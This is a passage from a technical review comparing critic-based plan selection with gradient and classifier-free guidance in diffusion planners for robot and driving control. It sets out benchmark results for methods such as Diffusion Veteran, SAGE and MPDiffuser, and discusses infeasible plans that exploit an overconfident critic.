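| Franka Kitchen | 83.8 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 64.5 |

Selection did best except in Franka Kitchen, where classifier-free guidance scored about five points higher. Guidance with the critic's gradient did worse than selection in all three sets of tasks, and in Franka Kitchen it did slightly worse than no guidance. Lu and colleagues suspect that a fixed target return hurts classifier-free guidance, because the return that can still be achieved changes during an episode.

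Tuning does not explain the result, because the researchers tuned the strength of both kinds of guidance and the target return for each task, whereas selection had no such settings. But selection generated 50 plans for every action and guidance generated only one, so the comparison does not control for computation. It also does not test selection among guided plans.

One-particle guidance is weak at choosing between modes, such as two routes through a maze. The critic's gradient may have the same weakness, because a critic trained to predict returns from noisy plans learns the average return of the plans each noisy plan could become. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

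The ranking also depends on the stride, as the AntMaze averages show.

| Stride | Selection | Critic's gradient | Classifier-free guidance | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 57.1 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 29.6 | 41.5 | 25.8 | 41.4 |
| 15 | 79.4 | 43.7 | 31.9 | 35.1 |
| 25 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 50.6 | 68.3 |

At strides of 1 and 5, selection did worse than both the critic's gradient and following a random plan, so its advantage in AntMaze holds only for planners with longer strides. On one of the large mazes at stride 5, random plans scored 16.8, while the plans the critic ranked highest scored 2.6. The paper does not investigate why.

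### Near-optimal data and coverage

Lu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the returns in each dataset. The Maze2D and AntMaze data contain many optimal or nearly optimal stretches of behaviour, while most of the Kitchen data are mediocre. The researchers propose that selection can beat guidance when a substantial share of the data is expert behaviour.

This is a hypothesis about coverage, meaning how often the base model produces good plans. If 5% of the plans from the current state are near-optimal, a batch of 50 contains at least one 92% of the time. At 1% the chance is 39%, and at 0.1% it is 5%. Guidance can in principle increase the share of near-optimal plans before selection.

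The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive, but it comes mainly from three groups of tasks, and the AntMaze histogram leaves out failed trajectories, which makes those data look better than they are. In Kitchen, selection still beat unguided planning by 19 points, so good plans cannot have been very rare there. The hypothesis can explain why classifier-free guidance won in Kitchen, but not why the critic's gradient failed.

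Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight tasks with a simulated robotic hand, such as opening a door or driving a nail. Selection averaged 69.5, classifier-free guidance 67.7, the critic's gradient 62.0 and no guidance 60.9. On the four expert datasets, selection averaged 115.4 and classifier-free guidance 111.7. On the four that mix human demonstrations with an imitator's attempts, they were nearly equal, at 23.6 and 23.8. This split fits the hypothesis, but selection's lead on the expert data comes almost entirely from the nail-driving task.

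### How much of the gap to Diffuser comes from selection

Diffusion Veteran beats Diffuser's published scores by a wide margin, but the two planners differ in more than their use of selection or guidance. Diffusion Veteran generates only states instead of states and actions together, uses a Transformer instead of a convolutional U-Net, and plans with longer strides instead of at every simulator step. Its scores with the critic's gradient in place of selection show how much these other changes matter.

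| Tasks | Diffuser | Diffusion Veteran, critic's gradient | Diffusion Veteran, selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 119.5 | 127.3 | 163.6 |
| AntMaze | 13.3 | 71.3 | 83.2 |
| Franka Kitchen | 54.1 | 62.3 | 83.8 |

In AntMaze, 58 of the 70 points remain without selection. In the other two groups, selection accounts for most of the difference. These shares depend on the order of the changes, because the components interact. When a U-Net replaces the Transformer and selection is kept, the Kitchen score is at most 32.0, well below Diffuser's. Generating actions along with states lowers the AntMaze score from 57.8 to 44.2 at stride 1, and to almost zero at longer strides.

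### Random plans against the critic's choice

A driving experiment separates the benefit of ranking plans with a critic from the benefit of generating more plans. In *RAPiD*, Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) distilled a diffusion planner for cars into one that needs only two denoising steps. They trained a critic on trajectories that a rule-based scorer had rated for safety, comfort and progress. The table gives results from nuPlan, a driving simulator, with other vehicles reacting to the car.

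| Plans generated | Choice | Overall score | No-collision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 79.20 | 0.943 |
| 32 | Random | 79.15 | 0.939 |
| 32 | Critic | 82.13 | 0.955 |

Choosing a plan at random gives no improvement, so the three-point gain comes from the ranking. This gain brings the distilled planner close to the original, which scored 82.80 but took 101 milliseconds per plan instead of 18. The experiment does not compare selection with guidance, and the critic's gradient was part of the distillation objective, so the critic had already influenced the planner. The score stopped improving beyond 32 plans. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the critic overestimating some plans, though diminishing returns from extra samples could also produce a plateau.

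### Plans that score well but cannot be carried out

A plan can get a high score by doing something impossible. Diffusion Veteran's maze critic is trained on data in which each time step subtracts one point from the return, so shorter routes have higher returns. If a generated plan reaches the goal in 60 steps by passing through a wall, the critic may score it higher than a real route of 100 steps. No recorded trajectory crosses a wall, so the critic had no examples from which to learn that such a plan fails.

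Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*. With 500 candidates per decision in Maze2D, selection sometimes chose plans that crossed walls or left the maze. The first author is a different Lu from Diffusion Veteran's, but the two teams overlap.

Their remedy, SAGE, adds a feasibility check to the selection step and leaves the planner and critic unchanged. One network learns a compact representation z of each state, and another learns to predict the next representation from the current one and the action a. The prediction error over the first K transitions is the plan's energy:

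E = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖ predicted zₖ₊₁ − planned zₖ₊₁ ‖₁

SAGE discards the 20% of plans with the highest energy E, then picks the remaining plan with the highest value of (critic's score − 0.1 · E). For example, a plan with a score of 0.9 and an energy of 3 gets 0.6, so it ranks below a plan with a score of 0.8 and an energy of 0.5, which gets 0.75. The energy check covers only the first ten transitions. Windows of 20 or more could lower performance because prediction errors build up.

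Shuffling the actions in short stretches of real trajectories tested whether energy detects impossible transitions. The energy rose sharply in those stretches. A corrupted step had higher energy than an intact one 94–99% of the time, depending on the domain.

Across 18 tasks, SAGE raised Diffusion Veteran's average score from 95.6 to 97.7 and added 6.8% to the planning time. The gain was 3.8 points in Kitchen, 2.9 in AntMaze and 1.5 in Maze2D, where it was within the margin of error. Gains of this size suggest that infeasible plans lower Diffusion Veteran's scores only slightly at its usual settings, although the filter may also miss some of these plans.

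The damage is much greater in a smaller problem. In *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making*, Balim, Li and Du (2026) tested a planner on balancing a pendulum upright without exceeding a speed limit. They varied the number of plans ranked and measured the actual success rate.

| Plans ranked | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 62% | 89% | 91% | 88% | 74% | 66% |
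| Planner with dynamics model | 69% | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 91% |

The planner alone follows the same rise and fall as the rare-exploit example. Its exploits are plans that look excellent but break the laws of motion. The decline appears in the true outcome rather than in a substitute such as a gold reward model.

The second row is for MPDiffuser, which corrects plans while generating them. At each denoising step, a second diffusion model adjusts the states to fit the planned actions, and the planner then updates states and actions together. This doubles the number of network runs. On three walking and running tasks, the planner alone scored 69.3, or 68.8 with twice as many steps, and MPDiffuser scored 74.4.

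Correction during generation can also do things that a filter cannot, because even a better filter has to choose from the same plans. Balim and colleagues trained dynamics models on up to 10,000 extra trajectories of random movements for a task in which a robot arm moves a block. MPDiffuser's success rate rose from 75% to 86%. An earlier method that uses its dynamics model only to choose among finished plans succeeded 60% of the time both without the extra data and with all of it.

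Ranking can also fail when the system being controlled changes after the reward model is trained. When Balim and colleagues weakened one ankle of a simulated walker, MPDiffuser scored 58.6 with a single plan and 51.0 when it ranked several, because the reward model still gave higher scores to movements that suited a healthy ankle. Ranking had made no difference before the defect.

### Where gradients get stuck

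Selection is limited to what the planner proposes, which may not include the unfamiliar solutions a new task needs. Gradients could help find them but, as in noise optimisation, may lead only to a nearby local optimum. In *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, Jeon, Min and Park (2025) studied tasks designed to expose this weakness.

In one task, a robot arm stacks blocks, and the reward has a broad, low peak at one location and a narrow, high peak at another. Most guided plans climb the broad peak. In another task, an agent in a maze must pass a piece of gold on the way to its goal. The reward used for the gradient sums the distances from every point on the path to the gold, so the gradient pulls the whole path towards the gold, although only one point needs to reach it.

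The tree-guided planner separates exploration from improvement. It first generates varied "parent" plans with a repulsive force that pushes them apart. It then picks a random point on each parent, keeps the path up to that point, adds some noise to the rest and denoises it again with the reward's gradient. Finally, it returns the best plan. Gradient guidance therefore starts from a nearly realistic plan instead of pure noise. For a simplified reward with two peaks, Jeon and colleagues prove that guidance from pure noise can end at a peak outside the data's subspace, while guidance from a slightly noised ordinary sample reaches the best one.

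| Task | Diffuser | Best of several guided plans | Tree-guided planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in a maze, one goal | 6.8 | 21.1 | 43.7 |
| Gold in a maze, several goals | 8.8 | 44.9 | 72.4 |
| Blocks, two reward peaks | 31.1 | 35.7 | 66.8 |

In the experiments with blocks, choosing among 6 to 24 guided plans barely improved on using a single plan. If guidance sends every candidate to the same poor local maximum, there is no better plan to select. The improvement came from the second stage. The score was 35.5 without that stage and 66.6 when only the repulsion was removed.

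These results do not show that gradients beat unguided selection, because the selection baseline also used gradients. Diffuser generated only one plan in the block task, so its score does not show how well guidance performs when given equal computation. The experiments support combining selection and guidance by generating varied plans first and applying gradients afterwards.

### Why some planners still use value gradients

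Value gradients remained in use after Diffusion Veteran. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) uses them to control how much risk a robot takes. Its critic predicts a range of quantiles of a plan's return instead of only the average. Guidance then follows the gradient of the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose one plan returns 100 nine times out of ten and −200 otherwise, while another always returns 60. The first has the higher average, 70, but its worst tenth of outcomes averages −200, so a cautious setting favours the second.

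Gong guides plans this way so that the user can change the attitude to risk during planning without retraining. On a simulated running task with occasional large penalties, guidance by the worst 5% of outcomes gave an average return of 408, and the worst tenth of episodes averaged 305. Guidance by the worst 20% raised the overall average to 452 but lowered the worst tenth to 271. RS-Diffuser also beat earlier risk-sensitive methods on most measures. However, this flexibility comes from the critic and does not depend on its gradient, because the user could change the attitude to risk just as easily by ranking unguided plans by the same quantiles. Gong did not compare the two approaches.

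Reddy and colleagues give the critic's gradient a small weight during training to nudge their driving planner towards safer manoeuvres it already produces. They then use selection to make the final choice.

An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, object to selection itself, though at the level of single actions. Once Diffusion Veteran has chosen the next state, its inverse dynamics model picks an action that people or robots in the data would plausibly have taken. Sampling several such actions and keeping the critic's favourite cannot find an action that the model never proposes, and trying more of them gives the critic more chances to overestimate one. An and Zhou therefore change the distribution of actions before sampling:

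new p(a) ∝ p(a given the planned transition) · [ p(a) under a value-trained policy / p(a) in the data ]^(1/β)

where β controls how strongly value counts. One version adds the difference between two networks' noise estimates at each denoising step, and another trains a single network to the same end. Compared with the researchers' own version of Diffusion Veteran, the first raised the Maze2D average from 159.5 to 168.9, and the second raised the AntMaze average from 81.2 to 85.7. Choosing among sampled actions also helped, but in Maze2D both new versions did better on every layout. The planner's choice of where to go next was the same as before, so these gains do not bear on how to select whole plans.
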